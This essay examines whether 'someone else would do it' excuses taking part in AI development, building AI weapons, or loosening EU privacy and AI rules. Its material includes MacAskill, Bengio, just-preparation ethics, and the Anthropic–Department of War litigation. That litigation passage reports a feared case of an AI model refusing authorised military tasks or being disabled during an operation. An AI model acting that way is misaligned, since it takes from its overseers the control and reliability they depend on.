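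Williams objected on grounds of integrity, meaning a person's ability to live by their deepest commitments. George has built his life partly around opposing these weapons. If he must take the job whenever doing so would produce the best results, then other people's plans decide what he does with his life. Glover was less sympathetic to this kind of argument, and more people may die if George refuses. Williams accepted that results matter, but he complained that utilitarians, who judge acts only by the total good they produce, find such cases too easy.

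### The case for taking the job

The philosopher William MacAskill gives the best defence of taking a morally doubtful job. He points out that well-paid jobs in controversial industries usually attract more applicants than there are places. His example is Sophie, who could work as an engineer for a petrochemical company and donate much of her salary. If she refuses, someone else will do the same work and probably keep the money. MacAskill argues that her accepting the job would leave nobody worse off, because her replacement would cause at least as much pollution, and would leave the people she helps better off. He thinks the world's poorest people would all ask her to take the job if they knew this.

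This argument is strong because it doesn't assume that only results matter. Sophie can justify herself to each person her company harms, as Jim can to the villagers. MacAskill's other example, a trader who speculates on wheat, is harder to justify. She makes different trades than her replacement would have, so different people suffer, and some of them could complain that she left them worse off. MacAskill thinks her career can still be justified if she does less harm overall than her replacement would. If she does as much harm or more, her donations have to do far more good than her trading does harm.

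MacAskill supports this with two historical cases. Oskar Schindler ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the money to save about 1,200 Jews. Friedrich Engels, a communist, worked at a capitalist firm he hated to pay for Karl Marx's research. Almost everybody admires Schindler, and MacAskill thinks Engels showed more integrity by taking the job than by refusing it.

MacAskill limits the argument in ways that people who borrow it tend to forget. He excludes what he calls "reprehensible" careers, such as working as a hit man or a concentration camp guard, even if someone else would do the job. He warns that people may burn out in a job they find repulsive, or absorb their colleagues' values and stop donating. He also puts great weight on the donations, because someone who keeps the salary does no more good than the person who would otherwise have been hired.

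Schindler deliberately ran his factories less efficiently than another manager would have. George, too, would reduce the harm only if he worked with less zeal than his rival for the job. To justify joining an AI company this way, an engineer would have to speed up its model development less than the next applicant would, and she would probably have to hide that intention from the company. If she works as hard as she can, she can't compare herself to Schindler. The argument fits safety researchers much better, because their employer hires them openly to reduce the danger.

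### Bengio's advice to safety staff

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, doesn't accept this argument even for safety researchers. On 8 October 2026 he published an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, addressed to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work". He doesn't condemn those who stay, and he acknowledges that they have far more information and resources than outsiders. But he thinks safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough, and sometimes conflicts with the company's main aim, making the next model easier to ship. In November he told CBS News that people who work on AI safety at these companies "in some ways, are contributing to this" (*We're racing towards huge dangers*).

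Bengio also rejects the companies' arguments about rivals. He thinks no country or company is ready to build such systems safely, so it doesn't help if a particular one gets there first. He suggests that fatalism in the industry is part of the problem, and quotes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, on colleagues who accept that the race is happening and try to do their own work as safely as they can. Bengio admits that he once believed what he needed to in order to continue research he loved.

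The usual answer is that if careful people leave, less careful people will replace them. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, published by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that MacAskill helped to found, argues that some roles let people reduce risk even if the company as a whole makes things more dangerous. Researchers at these companies may also do better work because they have stronger models, more computing power and better-informed colleagues.

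This answer relies on the claim that somebody worse would do the job. If the company would find somebody just as good, that is a reason to leave. Suppose a researcher's safety work at the company is worth 10 and her replacement's would be worth 9. By staying she adds 1, so she should leave if she could do work worth 5 at a nonprofit that would otherwise leave the post empty. If her replacement's work would be worth only 3, she adds 7 by staying, and should stay. The numbers are invented, but applying replaceability honestly means subtracting, for both jobs, what would be done without her.

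Bengio says that organisations like LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit he founded to build safe AI, are short of people. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work. He was recruiting, which is a reason to treat his advice with some care. Staff who stay have larger personal interests, since Anthropic's share offering made many of them millionaires.

Safety researchers can be useful outside the companies in more than one way. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team a few weeks before Bengio's letter, planned to join METR, which tests the companies' models. He argues in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety. If the companies keep their promise to admit outside evaluators, people like Benton can do part of the same work without helping to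 ship the product. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith moved in the opposite direction, leaving a grant-making foundation in November 2025 to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude, as he explains in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith).

People who leave may also change what the company does. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, the podcaster Rob Wiblin says that companies are afraid their staff will conclude their employer is "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire talented people. He recommends loud objections from inside, and sometimes a public resignation. A quiet resignation has little of this effect, and someone who has left can no longer object from inside.

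The hardest question is what would happen if everybody took Bengio's advice. Companies can easily replace one researcher who leaves, but if hundreds left at once they would have trouble finding qualified replacements. By Bengio's own argument, they would probably then struggle to make models fit to sell and have to slow down, but they might instead ship models with weaker safeguards. OpenAI's pauses in August and September are some evidence for staying, because they depended on people inside the company who could judge that its systems weren't secure. Neither side has good evidence about a mass departure, and the answer probably differs between jobs. Someone whose work mainly makes models more capable has a much weaker reason to stay than someone who can get a training run stopped.

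### When the excuse holds

Glover saw that it could be dangerous for people to believe that acts which make no difference are permissible, because they would use it to rationalise terrible behaviour. He discussed the idea of an "esoteric" morality, known only to those who could apply it properly. That is hardly practical, and a better protection is to be strict about the conditions. A company or worker who claims to do no harm because someone else would do the same can reasonably say so only if all of these are true:

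- They have good evidence, gathered before they act, that a substitute is willing and able.
- The substitute would do as much, as soon and as well.
- Their taking part doesn't make others go faster, and their refusal wouldn't lead others to hold back.
- They aren't taking part in something so bad that nobody should do it, whoever else would.

Someone who claims to be better than the substitute must actually behave better, in ways outsiders can check, and be prepared to stop if that is no longer true. A useful comparison is Christensen's "conditional exporter", who sells weapons only when the sale is not expected to make a difference. OpenAI's clause on relaxing its safeguards after a rival's careless release is similarly conditional. Christensen doubts that many real exporters are conditional, and a company that has never turned down profitable work because its condition was not met gives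 outsiders no reason to think it is an exception.

A company comes close to meeting all four conditions if the model it releases is no better than several that anyone can already download. The company with the most capable model can rarely meet them, because no one else can yet supply what it is about to release, and its competitors will learn from it. Among workers, the excuse is most plausible for those in ordinary jobs with many qualified applicants and least plausible for the few researchers companies compete to hire.

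Someone who meets every condition has answered only the objection about results. George may still refuse the job because he doesn't want to make chemical weapons, and he doesn't have to prove that refusing would save anyone.

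## May a state build AI weapons because its rival does?

A government has a better reason to copy a rival than most workers and companies do. An engineer who refuses to work on a weapon can expect the company to hire someone else, but a government that refuses to build one may leave its own people undefended. Philosophers have long asked when a state may go to war and how it may fight. In the past twenty-five years, some have also asked how it may arm itself beforehand, a subject they call *jus ante bellum*, or justice before war.

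### Justice before war

The rules for starting a war (*jus ad bellum*) require a just cause, usually defence against attack. They allow war only as a last resort, when it will probably succeed and won't do more harm than it prevents. The rules for fighting one (*jus in bello*) forbid soldiers to attack civilians deliberately or to harm them out of proportion to the military gain. Both sets of rules apply to acts of violence, whereas the rules for preparing for war (*jus ante bellum*) apply to what a state does in peacetime. These have to be based on risk, because a state may never use the weapons it builds. The philosopher Harry van der Linden holds that states should prepare in ways that make unjust wars, and unjust methods of fighting, as unlikely as possible.

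In *Jus Ante Bellum*, Wertheimer doubts that anyone can turn this aim into rules like the other two sets. He thinks a rule of war should be one that hostile states could agree to enforce, because each gains when the others obey it. Van der Linden's principle that a state must balance security against goods like education and health is sensible, but no world court could decide the right balance. A rule against endangering peace would also be hard to apply, because whether an act endangers peace depends on how other countries react.

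Ned Dobos goes further in *Ethics, Security, and the War-Machine* (2020) and questions whether states should have standing militaries at all. According to *Introduction* (2021), which opens a symposium on the book, he thinks a standing force would look like a worse idea if people counted the harms that don't appear in a budget. Armies sometimes overthrow the governments they serve, training people to kill can damage them morally, and a large force can frighten neighbours into arming.

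Cécile Fabre replies that a standing army lets a state protect people from violent attacks on their fundamental rights. This argument is convincing for a country with a hostile neighbour, since without an army it would depend on its allies or on the neighbour's goodwill. But it justifies weapons only as protection, so it doesn't cover AI weapons that a state builds because it dislikes being second. AI also changes the harms Dobos describes, because autonomous weapons would spare some soldiers from having to kill but make a coup easier.

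### The duties to test and to reassure

Regan and Davidovic (2023), in *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, agree with Fabre about armies and ask what the ethics of preparing for war requires for AI. They count a weapon as "AI-enabled" if AI helps choose targets, even if a person makes the final decision to fire, because the AI's advice can strongly influence what that person believes. They accept that a state may develop such weapons, given that others are doing so, but only if it fulfils two duties.

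The first is to test each weapon rigorously, and review whether it can comply with international law, before deploying it. AI systems often fail outside the conditions their designers planned for, and operators may not notice. In a crisis, a system that can't judge what an opponent intends could escalate a conflict that people would have calmed. Two opposing systems could also exchange attacks too quickly for anyone to intervene. Regan and Davidovic therefore want states to repeat the tests when a weapon moves to a new environment, and to introduce its functions gradually, as hospitals do when they give junior doctors more responsibility. The tests should also compare the weapon with alternatives that leave the task to a person.

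The second duty is to develop AI weapons in ways that are unlikely to set off a security dilemma. Regan and Davidovic fear that frightened states would deploy weapons without testing them. AI makes this more likely because it is software. A rival can't count it from a satellite, as America counted Soviet missile launchers, and any estimate soon goes out of date. Governments may also believe that whoever attacks first at machine speed will win. Regan and Davidovic suggest that states avoid talk of an "arms race" or of decisive advantage, publish how they test weapons, share information about safety, and perhaps let outsiders watch their systems work. They admit that a rival that learns how to make its weapons reliable also has better weapons.

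Under these duties, a state may build the same weapons as its rival, but it may not rush them because its rival does. If China deployed an untested targeting system, the United States would still have to test its own. The second duty also makes a state partly responsible for how its rival responds to it. If a government boasts of coming dominance and its rival rushes in response, the government is partly to blame for the rush it then cites as a reason to hurry.

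Wertheimer's objection has some force against the second duty, because nobody can predict exactly how a rival will react. But a state controls its own announcements and how much it keeps secret, and other governments can observe both. The duty to test meets his condition easily, since every country is safer when its enemies' weapons don't misfire.

American policy meets the first duty better than the second. The US defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, announced in May 2026 that new contracts would help make the military "an AI-first fighting force", according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026). Yet the department's directive on autonomy, cited in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), requires rigorous testing in realistic conditions before deployment.

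### Necessity, proportionality and success

Necessity is one of three tests for going to war that can also be applied to matching a rival's weapons. It means that a state should copy a weapon only if nothing less dangerous would protect its people. In Ukraine, jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, which gives both armies a strong reason to let drones finish their attacks alone. But both also fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which resists jamming and keeps a person in control. The cable limits the drone's range and can snag, so it isn't always a substitute. Still, a government that says it needs autonomous weapons should be able to explain why such options wouldn't work for the particular task.

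Defences against missiles and drones pass this test more easily than weapons that target people, because a human may be too slow to stop a swarm and a mistake usually destroys only a machine. But these defences can still kill people by mistake, as in 2003, when American Patriot missile batteries operating largely automatically shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq and killed three airmen.

Proportionality requires a state to weigh the harm that building a weapon may cause, including harm to people outside the rivalry, against the harm it prevents. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) reports that the UN human rights office has warned that autonomous weapons targeting people could become increasingly easy for armed groups and criminals to obtain unless governments prohibit them. A state that makes such weapons cheap and reliable adds to this danger even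 if it never misuses them. It should also count among the harms the weapons its rival will build in response.

The chance of success depends on the aim. A comparable weapon that arrives a year late may be good enough to deter a rival or blunt an attack. If the aim is to dominate, at most one of the rivals can succeed. An untested weapon may fail in either case. A government also has to repeat all three tests as the facts change, because a programme that was necessary when it began may continue after the need has passed, as the Manhattan Project continued after the German threat ended.

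The philosopher Michael Walzer argued in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that a state may break even the rule against killing civilians in a "supreme emergency". The danger must be imminent and as horrifying as a Nazi victory. He thought Britain's bombing of German cities might have been defensible early in the Second World War, when it seemed the only way to hit back, but not later, when the danger had passed. He also held that a leader who was right to give such an order would still be guilty of a wrong.

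The permanent dictatorship Aschenbrenner fears resembles the kind of threat Walzer had in mind. But the danger isn't imminent in Walzer's sense, because Chinese models trail American ones and there is little evidence that Beijing is trying to reach superintelligence first. The United States also has options that Britain lacked in 1940, including negotiation and chip controls.

Walzer's discussion of nuclear weapons offers a better argument for extending the idea of supreme emergency. He thought it immoral to threaten to destroy cities, but accepted that states might have to do so while their enemies could destroy theirs at any moment. "Supreme emergency has become a permanent condition," he wrote. A state could make the same claim about AI, but so could its rival, and an emergency that never ends is no longer an exception. Walzer called deterrence a bad way of coping and wanted states to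 look for a way out. The comparison also leaves out the risk of losing control of AI, since nuclear warheads don't act on their own.

### Limits that hold whatever the enemy does

An enemy's crimes don't release a state from the laws that protect people in war. Members of the Geneva Conventions of 1949 promise to respect them "in all circumstances". The general law of treaties usually lets a state suspend a treaty that another party has seriously broken, but not its humanitarian protections. The First Additional Protocol to the conventions, agreed in 1977, also forbids attacks on civilians in reprisal. However, the United States never ratified it, and a few members, including Britain, reserved some freedom to carry out reprisals. A state whose enemy uses AI to bomb indiscriminately must still distinguish civilians from soldiers when it uses its own AI weapons.

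Article 36 of the protocol requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use. Lawyers for the Red Cross count a weapon as new if the state hasn't had it before, so copying a rival's weapon doesn't avoid the review. China and Russia have joined the protocol, and the United States has reviewed its weapons since 1974 as a matter of policy. The duty's weakness is that each state judges its own weapons, usually in private. Regan and Davidovic note that the United States discloses its review process but not its reviews of particular weapons.

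Treaties about which weapons a state may own are easier to escape, because most let members withdraw. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have recently left the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, citing the threat from Russia, which never joined. Their withdrawal was a legal form of matching.

No treaty specifically covers autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. Governments have discussed one for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement with separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. By 2026 a group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch urged the convention's review conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 20 November, to allow one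 year for negotiating a binding protocol.

The conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026, and 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in October. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, still called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty remained possible. The Red Cross, which regretted the delay, wants governments to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest.

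The convention works by consensus, so a few governments can block a treaty that most want. Supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as the campaign against landmines did in the 1990s, but America, Russia and China all stayed out of the landmine treaty. An autonomous weapons treaty without them would set a standard for its members but do little to reassure a state that feared one of those three. The American and Chinese leaders' oral understanding about human control is too vague to take the place of a treaty.

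### Giving up biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons without waiting for its main rival, the Soviet Union, to do the same. The country had been developing them since the Second World War, and would now destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. Nixon's reasons were largely practical. Germs act slowly and unpredictably, and they can infect the side that uses them. America already had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack. Its research might also show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

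The Soviet Union was among the sponsors of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons but provided for no inspections. Soon afterwards, Soviet leaders secretly expanded their programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug manufacturer. Tens of thousands of people worked on diseases such as anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

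Some Soviet officials believed that America was cheating too. Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former American diplomat, has argued that a US deception operation may have encouraged that belief by feeding false secrets to Soviet intelligence. If it did, the operation weakened the example America was setting.

The American decision to give up biological weapons clearly didn't lead the Soviet Union to do the same, which is a serious problem for the view that setting a good example is enough. The decision still looks right, because American germs wouldn't have protected anybody from Soviet smallpox, but vaccines could, and the nuclear deterrent remained in place. When American officials learned of the Soviet programme, they didn't restart their own. The lesson may not carry over to all AI weapons, because a state can fight a disease without having a biological weapon but may need AI of its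 own to stop an attack by AI-guided drones. The case supports giving up weapons that add nothing to a country's defence, even when a rival keeps them.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

Companies that supply the military can also refuse to take part in some uses of AI, and one such refusal led to two lawsuits in 2026. Most of the facts are undisputed, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for these agencies allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

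In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth told the company that its concerns were "understandable", but that the department "had many other vendors to choose from" who had never raised them. He gave it three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk (a legal category for suppliers who might allow an adversary to sabotage military systems), or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits.

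In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) refused to drop Anthropic's limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and gave a different reason for each. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine these into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He considered such mass surveillance incompatible with democratic values. On weapons, he wrote that current models were not reliable enough and that proper guardrails didn't exist, though fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical" to national defence one day. The weapons limit therefore resembles Regan and Davidovic's duty to test, and Anthropic might drop it for a weapon that passed, but the surveillance limit would remain however well the technology worked. Amodei objected to these particular uses, not to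 military competition, and he strongly supports using AI to defeat "autocratic adversaries".

On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the department's negotiator, wrote to Amodei about a draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

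The government's best argument was that elected leaders, not a company, should decide how the military fights. Michael also wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation, but according to the evidence before the court, Anthropic couldn't access, alter or shut down a model once the department had it. Michael said the company had wanted the department to call for permission whenever it needed an exception. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reports that officials thought it unworkable to argue over individual cases with a supplier. But Anthropic's limits were contract terms, which the department could reject by buying elsewhere, and Amodei had offered to help it change suppliers.

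On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She accepted that the department may choose its own suppliers, but found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for publicly criticising it. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, applying a different law, ruled 2–1 for the department. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought the department had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary and authorised. The majority assumed the company's intentions were good, but considered this irrelevant. Lin had noted that the department tests each new model before using it, so it would have a chance to discover such a change.

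On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

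Anthropic's competitors were more willing to accept the department's terms. Before the break, OpenAI, Google and xAI had lifted their ordinary safeguards on the military's unclassified systems, Axios reported. OpenAI reached an agreement for classified systems on the day Trump acted. It said it shared Anthropic's two limits and added a third, on high-stakes automated decisions. But its contract allows "all lawful purposes", and bars OpenAI's models from directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI argues that the contract refers to those laws and policies as they stand now, so later changes wouldn't loosen it. It also relies on technical protections, because it controls how the models run and keeps them in the cloud, not on weapons.

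The Intercept (2026) pointed out that outsiders have no proof that these limits work, and Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called OpenAI's claims about surveillance "misleading at best". On 2 March OpenAI and the department added wording that prohibits deliberately tracking Americans, including with purchased data. Amodei had described that gap four days earlier, so Anthropic's refusal may have improved a competitor's contract.

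OpenAI also asked the department to offer the same terms to every AI company, and told the government that it shouldn't designate Anthropic a risk. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. On 1 May, however, the department announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, for "lawful operational use" on classified networks. A *New York Times* report in the Miami Herald describes the standard they accepted as "any lawful use", which Anthropic had resisted. Michael told CNBC that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner".

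The department found substitutes within about nine weeks, as the no-difference argument would predict. Anthropic kept its own model out of the two uses, at least under its contract, but could not stop the military from seeking other models for them. Anthropic told the appeals court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Other suppliers now know that refusing is expensive and that the department can replace them. Congress could remove the disadvantage of refusing by setting the same limits for every supplier, and the decision would then rest with elected officials, as the government says it should.

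## Must a jurisdiction lower its privacy and rights standards to compete?

A rival can put pressure on a country's ordinary laws as well as its choice of weapons. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President Vance warned that too much regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". On this view, privacy and safety rules slow developers down, so a rival with fewer rules pulls ahead. Abiri summarizes the resulting policy as "win first, tidy up later".

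The European Union is the best test of whether a jurisdiction must lower its standards to compete. It has some of the strictest digital rules of any large market and none of the leading frontier AI companies, and in 2025 it began to loosen those rules, citing competitiveness.

### Two answers to the argument for deregulation

Abiri accepts, for the sake of argument, that national security should decide the matter, but says that giving up regulation makes sense only if a lead in AI lasts, rules slow innovation, and the leader ends up safer. He thinks all three are false. On safety, he argues that the rules a country drops are often the ones that would protect it. If a government stops requiring companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA, for example, making a biological weapon becomes easier, whoever has the best AI.

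This is a good argument for keeping safety rules but a much weaker one for keeping privacy rules. Requiring a company to ask before training on someone's messages doesn't prevent a pandemic, so privacy rules need a separate defence.

Abiri's claim that rules don't slow innovation is less secure. He says that clear rules reduce uncertainty, that investment flows towards regulated markets, and that environmental standards "created Tesla and BYD". Much of the research he cites on regulation and innovation is about the environment, including a 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, who concluded that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness. But exhaust limits create demand for cleaner cars, whereas privacy rules restrict data that AI developers want to use. Tesla and BYD also received a lot of government support. Abiri himself cites the scholar Angela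 Huyue Zhang, who argues that China's lenient approach may give its AI companies a short-term advantage over European and American ones.

Arbel and Tokson's argument can hold even if regulation has drawbacks. They accept that an American lead is worth something, but only "on the margin", so governments should weigh it as one benefit among others. Governments already weigh competitiveness this way when they regulate prescription drugs, coal-fired power plants, toxic chemicals and cars. Crash tests make new cars more expensive and may help foreign carmakers, but hardly anyone thinks a country should abolish them for that reason.

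The argument that a jurisdiction need not lower its standards depends on the view that AI competition has no finish line. If a lead of a few months could bring a decisive strategic advantage, even a short delay might outweigh the benefits of any ordinary rule. But that would justify dropping only the rules that delay the most capable models. A rule about how banks use AI to judge loan applications doesn't delay them, so a government would need another reason to drop it.

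### What have European rules cost?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has been the EU's main privacy law since May 2018. It requires anyone who uses personal data to have a legal ground for doing so, such as the person's consent, and gives people rights to see their data and to object. Economists have found real costs:

- Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared young technology companies in Europe and America. After the GDPR took effect, the European ones raised less money, in fewer and smaller rounds.
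- Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store. About a third of the available apps left the store, and launches of new apps fell by half.
- Mert Demirer and colleagues used records from a large cloud-computing provider. European companies cut the data they stored by 26%, and their computing by 15%, relative to similar American companies.
- Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites dropped about 15% of their outside technology suppliers shortly after the law took effect. The sites tended to keep Google, so the market became more concentrated.

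Together, these results make it hard to believe that strict privacy law costs nothing, and they suggest that small companies bear more of the cost than large ones. But some of what the economists measured is the law's intended effect, since a company that deletes data it doesn't need will store less. The studies also cover the years before ChatGPT, and none measures the quality of AI models.

European users have also waited longer for some AI products:

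| Product | First release | EU release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard | March 2023 | July 2023 | 4 months |
| Anthropic's Claude website | July 2023 | May 2024 | 10 months |
| Meta AI | September 2023 | March 2025 | 18 months |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | 5 months |
| OpenAI's Sora | December 2024 | February 2025 | under 3 months |

Privacy law explains only some of these gaps. The Irish data protection authority held up Bard and objected to Meta's plans to train on Europeans' posts, but Apple blamed its delay on a competition law, the Digital Markets Act. European users and businesses went without the products for some months. The delays didn't slow frontier AI development, because the companies had already built the products and were offering them elsewhere.

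The clearest measurement of how losing access to an AI tool affects work comes from Italy, whose data protection authority made OpenAI withdraw ChatGPT for four weeks in spring 2023. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky tracked the output of Italian programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code. It fell by about half in the first two business days and then recovered, partly because people found ways around the block.

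The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, bans a few uses of AI and places heavy duties on "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. Nobody can yet measure the effect of these duties, the most demanding part of the act, because they have never applied. Separate rules for developers of large general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

### Why Europe is behind

The EU's own diagnosis comes mainly from Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank. In his September 2024 report on European competitiveness, he found that American companies had built about 70% of the world's foundation models since 2017. He partly blamed regulation. He counted around 100 EU laws aimed at technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks, and he thought that limits on storing and processing data made it harder to assemble large data sets for training AI. He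 also blamed a divided internal market, expensive energy and a shortage of capital for growing companies. His proposal that drew the most attention was additional investment of 750 to 800 billion euros a year.

The legal scholar Anu Bradford puts even less weight on regulation. In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), she argues that Europe trails America because of its fragmented market, weak capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws and difficulty attracting skilled migrants.

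A comparison with other countries supports her. Many countries with lighter rules than Europe's have no frontier company either. China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since 2021, is stricter than the GDPR in one respect, because companies can't rely on their own "legitimate interest" as a reason to use somebody's data, though they may make reasonable use of information that people have already published. Chinese companies came within months of the American frontier with that law in force, although it does little to restrain the Chinese state and it is unclear how strictly officials enforce it against AI developers. Most leading American developers are based in California, which has one of the strongest privacy laws in the United States.

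There is good evidence that the GDPR burdened small companies and delayed some products, but only weak evidence that it explains why Europe has no frontier developer.

### The digital omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to many digital laws. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Commission promised to save businesses five billion euros by 2029. Lawmakers dealt with the AI Act separately from the data protection rules.

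The changes to the AI Act are now law. Parliament approved them in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), and the Council, which represents the member governments, approved them on 29 June. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the high-risk rules, which were due to start on 2 August 2026, will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products. It also reports that the act will not apply directly to machinery, although the Commission may add AI requirements to the machinery rules.

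Lawmakers also made the act stricter in places. They banned AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, and they shortened the planned extension for companies to make AI-generated content identifiable.

Marilena Raouna, a Cypriot minister who spoke for the Council, called the law a step towards "a more competitive European Union" that would bring legal certainty. Legal certainty is the stronger argument. The technical standards that companies need in order to comply were not ready, and a government can reasonably postpone a rule that companies don't yet know how to follow, whatever its rivals do. The delay makes little sense as a response to a race, because the postponed rules concern uses such as hiring and credit, and the omnibus left the main duties on frontier developers in place.

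The data protection changes are not law. The most disputed one would let companies use personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of "legitimate interest", without people's consent. The Commission proposed it as Article 88c of the GDPR, and member governments in the Council rejected it in April 2026 (Agence Europe, *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*). By 21 May, similar wording was back in their draft (Tar and Newman 2026, *AI systems may rely on ‘legitimate interest,’ EU simplification package draft says*). On 21 October the Council adopted the provision, now numbered Article 88bis, as part of its negotiating position.

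The Council rejected the Commission's proposal to narrow the GDPR's definition of personal data. Its drafts also limited a proposed exemption for sensitive data, such as information about health or religion, that ends up in training data by accident. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* describes one version, in which the exemption did not cover anything people type into a chatbot.

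Parliament expects to agree on its own position in February 2027, and its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*.

Helen McEntee, the Irish minister who presented the Council's text, said it would simplify the rules while "maintaining high standards for data privacy and citizens' rights" (The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*). Some supporters of reform thought the governments had been too timid. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) criticized the move of much of the reform from the binding text to explanatory passages and regulators' guidance.

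Civil-liberties groups had the opposite complaint. Max Schrems, an Austrian lawyer whose lawsuits ended two agreements on sending European data to America, called the Council's text "a digital expropriation of Europeans" in *AI* (2026), a statement from noyb, the group he founded. He thinks the text would mainly benefit American companies such as Google and Meta, which have collected personal data for decades. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of more than 50 organisations, objects to the reasoning behind the whole package. Its adviser Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal says in Clubic's *EDRi : « On a l’impression que la Commission écoute davantage »* (2026) that the Commission never really showed that the law, rather than poor enforcement, caused the problems.

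People disagree about what Article 88bis would do. According to noyb, it would make nearly any use of personal data lawful as long as AI was involved. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, is also critical, but reports that companies would still have to rely on the GDPR's existing legitimate-interest clause and that people could still object. They also differ about the vote. noyb lists Germany among the supporters, while Rudl says Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position.

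### What "competitiveness" would have to prove

The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects private life in Article 7 and personal data in Article 8. Article 52 sets out when a law may limit such rights. Judges usually work through these questions:

1. Does a sufficiently clear law set the limit?
2. Does the limit leave the essence of the right intact?
3. Does it serve an objective of general interest, or protect other people's rights?
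4. Will it actually help to achieve that objective?
5. Is it necessary, or would something less intrusive work about as well?
6. Is the benefit large enough to justify the harm to the people affected?

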